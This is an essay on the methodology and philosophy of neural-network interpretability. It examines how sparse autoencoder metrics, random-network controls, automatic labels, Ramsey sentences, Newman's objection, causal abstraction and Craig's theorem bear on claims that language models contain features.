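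The recovery score compared each true direction with the closest direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

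In a second test, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as seems to happen in real networks. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A researcher could not have told from the 71% alone that most of the features were missing.

This grid is more crowded than a real layer. Here 20 features share 100 dimensions, whereas the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions. But TopK's success in the first test shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, at least when all features were equally common. The features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best,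 and the others matched the true directions poorly even though they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Real networks don't come with a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the instrument in another way. They crippled autoencoders by fixing some of their parts at random values and checked whether the usual measures of quality noticed. In the notation used earlier, the encoder's rows W and offsets b determine when each latent is active, and the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, … determine what it adds to the reconstruction. There were three crippled versions:

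- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the rows of W stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these with ordinary autoencoders on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To test interpretability, they had a language model predict from a latent's automatic label which of 100 other passages would activate that latent. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that latent alone classifies them. Causal editing transfers latent values from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris". The network should then place Paris in Japan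 but still say that people there speak French, and the score averages success on both.

On each of the last three measures, the best crippled version came close to the ordinary autoencoder or passed it: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single version achieved all three. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

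| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These scores are less damaging than the headline comparison suggests. Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing. An edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.50 on causal editing, because it gets no credit for changing the target and full credit for leaving everything else alone. Fully random dictionary directions, at 0.55, are therefore only slightly better than no edit. The version that matches the trained autoencoder uses the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to something it learned. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine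 to 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

Which part is random also matters, because the encoder determines whether a latent is active, and both versions with a restricted decoder train their encoders freely. Convincing labels for their latents therefore don't show that latents with random activation conditions would get convincing labels too. The version with a frozen encoder tests this, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. That is still a lot for latents with untrained encoder directions. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing selects those.

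Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. Over three training runs for each version, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the crippled versions in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better at sparse probing in 21. But a good score on one of these measures is weak evidence that the network uses a particular dictionary direction, because directions that could barely move from a random start score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a new type of autoencoder should also train the crippled versions and report the gap on each measure. Switching to TopK, which did best on artificial data, doesn't remove the problem, because its crippled versions also scored close to the trained one on Gemma's activations.

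### Networks with random weights

A biologist can also check for artefacts by looking at an empty slide. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, leaving the autoencoder intact and randomising the network. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In others they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, or used the model as it was before training. These networks have learned little or nothing about language, so an autoencoder shouldn't find learned concepts in them.

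For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model label them. They then marked tokens in new texts, some of which activated the latent, and asked the language model to use the label to judge which markings were right. The label scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model they tested, but differed more in small models. They also mention contrary earlier results, in which label scores did separate trained from random networks with a single layer, and autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

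A control experiment helps to explain the overlap. Heap and colleagues gave every token in the trained network a new random vector each time it occurred, so that "bridge" in one sentence had nothing in common with "bridge" in the next. Label scores then fell to about chance. So the procedure, unlike the stuck thermometer, responds to something that is present in random networks and absent when a word no longer has the same vector each time it occurs.

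The latents in random networks may simply be responding to the words themselves. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent, and how evenly. In random networks, activity was usually concentrated on one token or a few, at every layer. In trained networks, it was more spread out in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to detect, and that random networks preserve or even amplify it, but they leave the mechanism open.

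A latent that is active on the word "bridge" in a random network may accurately indicate the input word, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to something the network learned. In terms of the ratio above, a high label score is good evidence that the activations carry consistent information about the text but, in large models, poor evidence that training put a concept there. Shapere's requirement of a theory of the source is not met here, even though the receptor works. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such result with a random network and measuring how abstract the latents are.

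### Errors in the label

The encoder can also respond reliably to a real property while the label names a different one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested latents in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that a language model had labelled. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" largely fit its label. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

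A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". It appears to track the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" but wrote "casket". This supports the "coff" interpretation, since suppressing the latent removed a string of letters but not the idea of a coffin. The error is easy to miss because coffee is a much more common topic than coffins, so the wrong label correctly predicts most of the latent's activity.

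Other labels failed in other ways. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on photographic exposure. One labelled as being for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. The researchers did not choose these examples at random, so they don't show how often labels are wrong.

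The philosopher Tim Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains why a set of examples can't establish which label is right. A researcher sees only part of a concept's extension, which is everything the concept applies to, and many concepts fit that part. Where a person sees an aeroplane in a picture, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Choosing the best label from a list doesn't help if the right one isn't on the list, an objection known as the bad lot argument. An automatic labeller isn't restricted to a fixed list, but it still has to generate "the token coff" as a candidate before it can choose it.

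Räz recommends something close to Hacking's argument from independent instruments. If methods with different weaknesses find the same concept, we should be more confident in it, although the result is only as good as the methods combined. To support a label, the methods also need different examples. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on passages about coffee and passages about football, and it agrees with the layer 29 latent on all of them. If no passage mentions a coffin, both could be tracking "coff", so their agreement wouldn't show that the latent tracks coffee, just as two pictures of the same damaged bacteria can agree because both show the damage. Räz also proposes testing methods on artificial data whose intermediate concepts are known in advance.

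Researchers had similar trouble with labels before sparse autoencoders became common, when many looked for concepts in single neurons or other single units. Freiesleben (2023) reviewed this work in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. By his criteria, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network dissection, a well-known method, compared the image regions that activated a unit with regions people had marked as, for example, "aeroplane". It divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. Even the best examples scored only about 30%, and 4% was enough for the method to assign a concept to a unit. In one network, up to 37 units counted as aeroplane units.

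Removing such units lowered accuracy on a class of images by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben attributed part of the enthusiasm to confirmation bias, because people who look for human concepts in ambiguous pictures tend to find them. Most of his evidence concerned single units in image classifiers, so it doesn't count directly against directions in language models. But the study of the coffee latents used his two criteria, and the layer 29 latent fails both for "coffee" while meeting them fairly well for "coff".

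If researchers relabel that latent as "the token coff", they can reasonably claim to be observing something. They know the source because they wrote the text, and they can add or remove the token and watch the latent's activation change. They would have many more alternatives to rule out for a label such as "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", which the same study found to fit a latent in layer 17. Yet abstract labels matter most to a claim that a network has learned concepts, because an autoencoder can also find latents for single tokens in a random network.

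## Features as theoretical terms

A term can be theoretical because it names something people can't observe, in the philosopher's sense, or because it gets its meaning from the theory that uses it. "Force" is theoretical for both reasons. Physicists learn what the word means from Newton's laws, and someone who knew no laws about forces wouldn't know what to measure. A researcher can therefore admit that nobody has observed the bridge feature and still claim to know what "feature" means, because the word gets its meaning from a theory of how networks store information.

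### Sneed's criterion

The philosopher Joseph Sneed turned this idea into a test in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a term is theoretical relative to a theory if every method for determining what the term applies to rests on some axiom of that theory. A method rests on an axiom if using the method is justified only when one assumes the axiom. "Force" is theoretical relative to classical mechanics because every way of measuring a force relies on Newton's laws of motion or on a law about some particular kind of force. "Distance" is not theoretical relative to classical mechanics, because people can measure distances without relying on any of these laws.

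Evolutionary biologists use general statements, rather than axioms like those of physics, to decide whether two DNA sequences are homologous, meaning descended from a common ancestor. For example, homology is more likely if it takes fewer mutations to turn one sequence into the other. Interpretability researchers don't have such axioms either, but the corresponding statements for "feature" would be linearity (a network represents each feature as a direction) and sparsity (few features are active at once). Sneed wrote about physics, so applying his criterion to these hypotheses is an extrapolation.

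Matching a sparse autoencoder's latents with features depends on both hypotheses, because researchers would have little reason to do it if features weren't directions or if most of them were active all the time. Using a linear probe depends only on linearity, since the probe learns from labelled examples instead of a sparsity penalty. Using a non-linear probe or reading the text to check whether it mentions the bridge depends on neither.

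Whether these last two methods find the feature, or only something correlated with it, depends on the definition. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a layer as a feature, so finding one doesn't require assuming linearity or sparsity. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure, but it could be a curve. On both definitions, "feature" isn't theoretical relative to these hypotheses. For someone who defines features as the hidden directions that a network has packed into too few neurons, the term is much closer to "force", because every method then has to assume that such directions exist. "Activation" and "latent" count as non-theoretical on any of these definitions, because running the network and the encoder yields their values even if both hypotheses are false.

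Sneed also noticed that physicists can't test a law about forces without measuring some forces, and can't measure any forces without assuming such a law. Researchers who use autoencoders to find features have the same problem if they want to test linearity on those features, because they assumed linearity to find them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) similarly ask what researchers can learn about how networks encode information if their methods already assume an answer.

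### The Ramsey sentence of a small theory

In an essay of 1929, Frank Ramsey suggested a way of stating theories that avoids the circle. He replaced each theoretical term with "there is something that …" and left the rest of the theory alone. Ramsey compared the result to a story that begins "Once upon a time", because later sentences about the characters make sense only as parts of that story. The rewritten theory, now known as its Ramsey sentence, has exactly the same observational consequences as the original. (Craig's theorem gives another method, which removes the theoretical terms without putting "there is something" in their place.)

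Consider a theory about a bridge feature F, with two axioms:

- Every input about bridges activates F.
- Every input that activates F raises the probability that the network will produce the word "bridge".

Write B(x) for "input x is about bridges" and R(x) for "input x raises the probability of 'bridge'". A researcher can check B by reading the text and R by reading the output. For every input x, the theory is then:

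B(x) → F(x) and F(x) → R(x)

Its Ramsey sentence is:

There is some property X such that, for every input x, B(x) → X(x) and X(x) → R(x).

This sentence is true exactly when B(x) → R(x) for every input x. Suppose first that there is such an X. Every input about bridges has X, and every input with X raises the probability of "bridge", so B → R holds. Now suppose that B → R holds and nobody knows anything about the inside of the network. Let X be B itself. The first part then holds because every input about bridges is about bridges, and the second part is the regularity we assumed.

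A feature tied only to inputs and outputs therefore adds nothing to the regularity between them. The Ramsey sentence would be true even of a machine that looked up each answer in a table. *Causal abstraction*, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm, has a similar limiting case. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a list of a task's inputs and outputs counts as a causal model with two variables, and as an abstraction of any network that produces those outputs.

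The arrows above leave out causation, but "activates" is a causal word, and a text's being about bridges doesn't cause itself. Requiring X to be a state inside the network barely helps. Let X apply to an input whenever its complete set of activations in layer 12 matches the set produced by some text about bridges. Every text about bridges then has X. Any other text with X leads to the same computation from layer 12 onwards as the bridge text it matches. It therefore produces the same output, and raises the probability of "bridge" too. X is now an internal state that inputs cause and that causes outputs, and it still exists whenever B → R holds.

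### How many things can play the part

The choice X = B is only one of many. Suppose a researcher tests 100 texts, of which 10 are about bridges. The network raises the probability of "bridge" on those 10 and on 5 others, perhaps about rivers and tolls. X must include the 10 texts about bridges and exclude the 85 on which the probability doesn't rise. Each of the other 5 can be in or out, so 2⁵ = 32 different sets satisfy the theory.

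Carnap accepted this looseness. He held that a theory only partially interprets its theoretical terms, narrowing down their possible meanings without settling on one. Later philosophers made this precise by calling a sentence true if it holds on every permitted interpretation, false if it fails on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. "This text activates F" is then true of the 10 texts about bridges, false of the 85, and indeterminate for the 5 in between. Researchers can settle some of those 5 cases later by adding axioms.

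Carnap put all of a theory's factual content into its Ramsey sentence. The rest, now called the Carnap sentence, is the verbal convention that if anything satisfies the theory, F does.

In "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970), David Lewis defined a theoretical term as the name of the one thing that plays the role described by the theory. The bridge feature would be the one property that texts about bridges have and that raises the probability of "bridge". Lewis held that a term names nothing if nothing plays its role or if several things do. Several properties play the role in the example, so "the bridge feature" has no referent there, even though the Ramsey sentence is true. According to *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020), Lewis found Carnap's convention unduly instrumentalist in such cases, because it lets the terms name the parts of "some realization or other".

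The difference matters when two latents fit the same label. Lewis would conclude that the label has failed to pick out a feature, while Carnap would conclude only that researchers have not yet said enough about what the label means. In either case, researchers need a theory that fewer latents fit.

Lewis also allowed the basic vocabulary of a definition to include non-observational terms, as long as people understood them before the new theory came along. "Activation", "layer 12" and "direction" all qualify. Keeping these words in the Ramsey sentence and replacing only "feature" gives researchers a way to rule out candidates such as B.

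### Requiring a direction in layer 12

Suppose the theory adds that F is active when layer 12's value along some direction exceeds a threshold. Write a(x) for the layer's activations at the last token of input x, and d · a(x) for their value along direction d. The new Ramsey sentence is:

There is a direction d and a threshold t such that, for every input x, if B(x) then d · a(x) > t, and if d · a(x) > t then R(x).

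This still implies B → R, but B → R no longer implies it. Imagine a layer with only two activations. Texts about bridges produce either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and texts that don't raise the probability of "bridge" produce either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The regularity can hold perfectly, because later layers can combine the two activations in a non-linear way. Now suppose that some direction (p, q) with threshold t satisfied the new sentence:

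- The texts about bridges require 0 > t and p + q > t.
- The other texts require p ≤ t and q ≤ t, so p + q ≤ 2t.

Since t is negative, 2t is less than t, so p + q would have to be both above and below t, and no direction works. The claim that the network has a bridge direction can therefore be false even when every claim about inputs and outputs is true, as someone who believes in features presumably wants.

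How much the claim gains depends on the number of texts. A direction and a threshold define a hyperplane, which is a flat boundary through the space of activations. In a layer with n activations, a hyperplane can divide n + 1 texts in any way, unless their activations all lie on one hyperplane. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations in a layer, so a researcher who sorted 2,305 texts into two groups at random could expect to find a direction that separates them. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, such a direction exists for exactly half of the possible divisions of 4,610 texts, and this share soon falls to almost zero as more texts are added.

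The claim "there is a bridge direction in layer 12" is therefore hardly more informative than B → R if it covers only 100 texts, but it is a bold hypothesis if it covers a million varied ones. The sentence above is bold because it covers every possible input. However, the evidence for it comes from a sample, and a direction that fits a small sample is not evidence until it also works on new texts.

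Even then, later layers might not use the direction. To rule this out, the theory would also have to include the claim that lowering the value on a text about bridges lowers the probability of "bridge".

### Newman's objection

The trick of letting X be B is a small case of a nearly century-old objection to structural realism, the view that science can tell us how unobserved things are related but not what they are like in themselves. Bertrand Russell defended a version of this view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He thought that we perceive only the effects of physical objects and can infer from these effects only the structure of their causes. John Worrall revived the view in 1989 for a different reason. Physicists had given up the ether, through which light waves were supposed to travel, but kept the equations that described the waves. Worrall suggested believing in the structure that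 survives such changes.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied to Russell that a claim about structure alone tells us almost nothing. One such claim might be that three unobserved things form a chain, in which the first bears some relation to the second and the second bears it to the third. In mathematics any set of pairs counts as a relation, so any three things form such a chain. For a coin, a tree and the Moon, the relation could be one that holds only between the coin and the tree and between the tree and the Moon. The claim is therefore true as long as three things exist. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had overlooked this.

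William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that Ramsey sentences have the same problem. Roughly, if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains enough things. The theoretical part adds only a claim about how many things there are. In the bridge example, X could be B because any set of inputs counted as a property.

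Lewis answered by restricting what counts as a property, in a 1984 reply to a similar argument by Hilary Putnam about how words refer to things. He held that some properties are natural, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Having negative charge is natural, but being either a coin or the Moon isn't. If "there is some property" covers only natural ones, most of the invented candidates are ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same restriction helps Lewis's own definitions, because it makes it more plausible that only one thing plays each part.

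Newman had already considered a similar restriction to real relations and thought that Russell couldn't use it, because claiming that a relation is real rather than made up means claiming to know more than its structure. This would be a serious problem for a strict structural realist, but interpretability researchers aren't limited to structure. They have every weight and activation, and they can require that features be directions. They still need a reason to think that directions are the natural properties of a network. The linear representation hypothesis would provide one, but counting only directions as natural would exclude good candidates, such as the circles that some models use to represent the days of the week.

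### What causal abstraction requires

The Ramsey sentences above describe what happens when a network runs normally. Causal abstraction also covers what happens when researchers intervene on it. They treat an algorithm as a set of variables, each of which depends on others, and check for each variable whether some part of the network behaves like it.

Take a task in which the input is four symbols, and the correct answer is yes if the first pair and the second pair are alike in being matched or unmatched. One algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables:

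- v₁ records whether the first two symbols are the same.
- v₂ records whether the last two symbols are the same.

The algorithm answers yes if v₁ and v₂ have the same value. On the input AABB, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. On ACBB, v₁ is "different". If someone runs the algorithm on AABB but copies in the value of v₁ from ACBB, the variables disagree and the answer changes to no.

A network that implements this algorithm should have a part that corresponds to v₁, and copying that part's value from one run to another should change the network's answer in the same way that copying v₁ changes the algorithm's. Researchers repeat this swap, called an interchange intervention, on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

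To find the right part, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of equally many numbers. They replace some of the new numbers with those from the other run and convert the list back into activations. The parts are neurons if the map changes nothing, and directions if it is a rotation. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple.

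### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have some activations that would lead to it. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables.

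The proof relies heavily on the assumption that every input produces a unique set of activations. Those activations then contain all the information about the input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, assign the value that the algorithm would give to v₁, and, after the swap, convert the new list into activations that lead to the right answer. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

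They therefore tried to learn such maps. For the task with two pairs, they trained a small three-layer network, which answered more than 99% of the inputs correctly. With rotations, the accuracy for the algorithm above fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had also found. With a flexible non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. So where the network seemed to store v₁ and v₂ depended on the kind of map. The most flexible map reached over 80% even in networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. Guessing would score about 50% if the task's two possible answers were equally common.

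In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable was the order of the two names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task, yet models of every size could be mapped to the algorithm with 100% accuracy when their weights were random, so the map must have supplied much of the solution. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

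The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the beginning. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. If a claim about the network should depend on what the network has learned, rotations give the more sensible result, because their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

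One algorithm, which copies the first symbol into its intermediate variable, didn't fit, and every kind of map stayed at around 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the map was too small to use it. So the theorem can be true even when researchers fail to find the map it guarantees.

### The comparison with Newman

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this theorem to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle argued against the idea that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's steps. With no limits on the mapping, even a rock or a wall would implement almost any computation. Many philosophers thought they could avoid this result by also requiring the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues regard the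 theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind, because it holds even when the mapping must respect causes and interventions.

They don't mention Newman, and neither do Sutter and colleagues. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, applies structuralist philosophy to neural networks but addresses a different question. He classified five machine learning papers by the view of structure they imply and found no structural realism in any of them. One person did all the classification, and the five papers date from 2020 or earlier, so his result is weak evidence about current work on features. No published source seems to compare the theorem with Newman's objection, so the comparison here is an extrapolation.

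Newman showed that a set of things has any structure you like if it has enough members. For a Ramsey sentence to be true, its observational consequences must also be true. Sutter and colleagues' theorem requires a network that has enough room for the algorithm's variables and gives the right answers on the task. In both cases, the claim about hidden structure follows from facts about size and behaviour because there is no limit on how the hidden parts may be grouped. The theorem also goes further than the bridge example. With an unrestricted map, describing what happens when researchers change a bridge feature adds very little to its content, although it had seemed that this would help.

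Newman's relation can be defined just by listing the pairs, whereas an alignment map has to be reversible and researchers have to find it, which takes data and computing power and sometimes fails. A network in which only very complicated maps work is different from one in which a rotation works, even if both meet the definition of implementing the algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which treats directions as the natural properties. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable for someone with independent grounds to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. For anyone else, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They were inclined to take the results on Pythia as support for linearity but couldn't formally justify doing so. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's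 own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task too.

A subtler problem with linear maps is that they can make a feature appear to control an output it doesn't affect. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

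To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that the value along the model's number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The map picks out a direction halfway between the gender and number directions, with weights of about 0.71 on each. For a sentence about one man, the combined value is 0.71 × (−3) + 0.71 × (−1), or about −2.8. For a sentence about one woman, it is about 1.4. Copying the woman's value into the man's sentence raises the combined value by about 4.2, which adds 3 to both the gender and number values. The number value goes from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are", even though both subjects are singular and the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

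*Parasite Features* calls such a combination a parasite feature. One direction distinguishes the inputs, an unrelated one changes the output, and the map joins them. Real models often have directions that separate inputs by a property they don't use for the task, even though nobody added neurons for that purpose. Distributed alignment search found parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *Parasite Features* defines a feature by what determines its value and what it does to the output, much as B → F and F → R defined F. A parasite feature appears to meet both parts of this definition during the intervention, but the two parts are unrelated when the model runs normally.

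A different kind of restriction limits which parts the map may mix. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give an example with two variables, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1. One could describe the same system with Y₁, which is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and Y₂, which equals X₂. No information is lost. But setting X₁ to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁ rather than setting Y₁ to a fixed value. Finding X₁ also requires both Y₁ and Y₂, so neither variable represents it alone.

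Zaghw and colleagues proved which changes of description are always safe once researchers have assigned each concept to a block of variables. Researchers can change the description within each block in any reversible way and reorder the variables, as long as they keep track of which ones belong together. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction that could have been built on those blocks. The result doesn't assume linearity, which is an advantage when a network represents a concept as a circle. But it applies only after someone has chosen the blocks, so it can't show that the choice was natural.

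Geiger and colleagues instead accept the unrestricted definition. If a complicated map lets researchers control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they see no reason to deny that the network implements the algorithm. Their only reservation is that not every such fact explains much. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and a map that works like a lookup table doesn't help with that.

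The experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model handles names in general should have been accurate on new ones too. Geiger and colleagues also describe a case in which linear maps helped with prediction. Researchers had located the variables a model uses to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and this helped them predict whether the model would still be right when they gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

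But success on new inputs isn't enough if they are too similar to the old ones. The accuracies of 80% and 100% in networks with random weights were measured on test examples that the maps hadn't seen in training. The problem appeared only with the new names. Someone who claims that a network has a bridge direction would need a comparable test, such as finding the direction in English texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and then trying it on Japanese ones.

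Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Lewis, by contrast, thought that natural properties are natural regardless of what anyone wants to know. If the choice of map depends on what researchers are trying to predict, a direction could count as a feature for one purpose and not for another. The Ramsey sentence would then need to specify the purpose as well as the layer.

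## Whether features can be replaced by a description of behaviour

A Ramsey sentence drops the word "feature" but still claims that there is something inside the network. Someone who only wants to predict what the network will write might wonder why a theory needs that claim. If features connect inputs to outputs, perhaps researchers could state those connections directly and leave the features out.

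### The theoretician's dilemma

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued against using inner states to explain behaviour. Suppose that going without water makes an animal thirsty, and that thirst makes it drink. If each step follows a law, then a law must also connect going without water with drinking. Skinner thought psychologists should study that law and "avoid many tiresome and exhausting digressions" about thirst.

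Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, extended the argument to theoretical terms in every science:

1. If a theory's terms and principles serve their purpose, they establish definite connections among observable phenomena.
2. If they establish such connections, laws that mention only observable phenomena could replace them, so they are unnecessary.
3. If they don't serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary.
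4. They either serve their purpose or they don't.
5. Therefore, they are unnecessary.

Hardly anyone would dispute steps 3 and 4. The argument depends on whether a theory's only purpose is to connect observations, and on whether observational laws can always do this instead.

Theoretical terms can sometimes clearly be replaced by observable ones. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. For illustration, Hempel counted weight and volume as observable and specific gravity as theoretical. But he defined specific gravity as weight divided by volume, so one can write "weight divided by volume" in the law and make exactly the same predictions.

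Most theoretical terms have no such definition. Scientists usually tie them to observation only in part, as Carnap did with his test sentence for temperature. Hempel found no conclusive argument for or against the possibility of defining all theoretical terms observationally. Craig's theorem provides a way to eliminate theoretical terms without defining them.

### Craig's theorem

The logician William Craig published his theorem in 1953 and a less technical account of it in 1956. The theorem applies to any theory whose axioms and proofs can be checked mechanically and whose terms can be sorted mechanically into theoretical and observational ones, wherever the line between them is drawn. For any such theory, there is a second set of axioms, also mechanically checkable, that contains only observational terms. Its theorems are exactly those of the original theory that contain no theoretical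 terms.

The trick for finding these axioms works as follows:

1. A program generates every possible proof from the theory's axioms, one after another, and writes down what each one proves.
2. It deletes every theorem that contains a theoretical term. The others form an endless list S₁, S₂, S₃, and so on.
3. This list may not be usable as a set of axioms, because there may be no way to check that a sentence isn't on it. A sentence that is missing from the first million entries could still turn up later.
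4. The program therefore replaces S₂ with "S₂ and S₂", S₃ with "S₃ and S₃ and S₃", and so on, so that entry number n contains n copies of the same sentence.
5. Now anyone can check. Entry number n is at least n symbols long, so a sentence of 40 symbols can only be among the first 40 entries. One runs the program until it has written 40 entries and compares.

Repeating a sentence doesn't change what follows from it, so the new axioms have the same consequences as the original list.

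Hempel showed why these axioms are enough for deduction. Suppose a scientist can use the theory to deduce observation O₂ from observation O₁. Then the theory implies "if O₁, then O₂". This sentence contains no theoretical terms, so it is on the list. Anyone who has the list and observes O₁ can therefore deduce O₂.

The small theory of the bridge feature consists of B → F and F → R. For this theory, the list contains B → R and everything that follows from it, such as "an input that doesn't raise the probability of 'bridge' isn't about bridges". B → R alone would be enough, but Craig's method produces infinitely many axioms even when one is enough. Craig also proved that no general method can determine whether a finite number is enough. He admitted, in a remark that Hempel quotes, that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

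The theorem shows that we can deduce observations from other observations without theoretical terms, but not that the terms are meaningless or refer to nothing. It also doesn't apply to most current claims about features, because a label such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" is too vague for a program to derive anything from it. Statistical rules would be precise enough, such as one that gives the probability that a text mentions coffee at each level of a latent's activity.

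Hempel came to doubt the view of theories behind his essay. On that view, a theory consists of axioms in a theoretical vocabulary and sentences that link those axioms to observation. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes lectures from 1969 and 1970 in which Hempel called this view misleading, though "not strictly untenable".

### A complete table of behaviour

Neither Hempel nor Craig wrote about neural networks, so what follows extrapolates from their work. Removing features from a description of a network's behaviour takes less logic than removing electrons from a physical theory. If a network is deterministic, the same prompt always produces the same probabilities for the next token. If prompts also have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them. In principle, one could list every prompt with the probabilities it produces. This table would completely describe the network's behaviour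 without mentioning features or activations.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 10 tokens, the number of rows is

50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶,

or about 10⁴⁷. A computer that filled in a billion rows per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Each additional token multiplies the number of rows by 50,000, so with 11 tokens the table would have more rows than the Earth has atoms. Current models accept prompts of many thousands of tokens.

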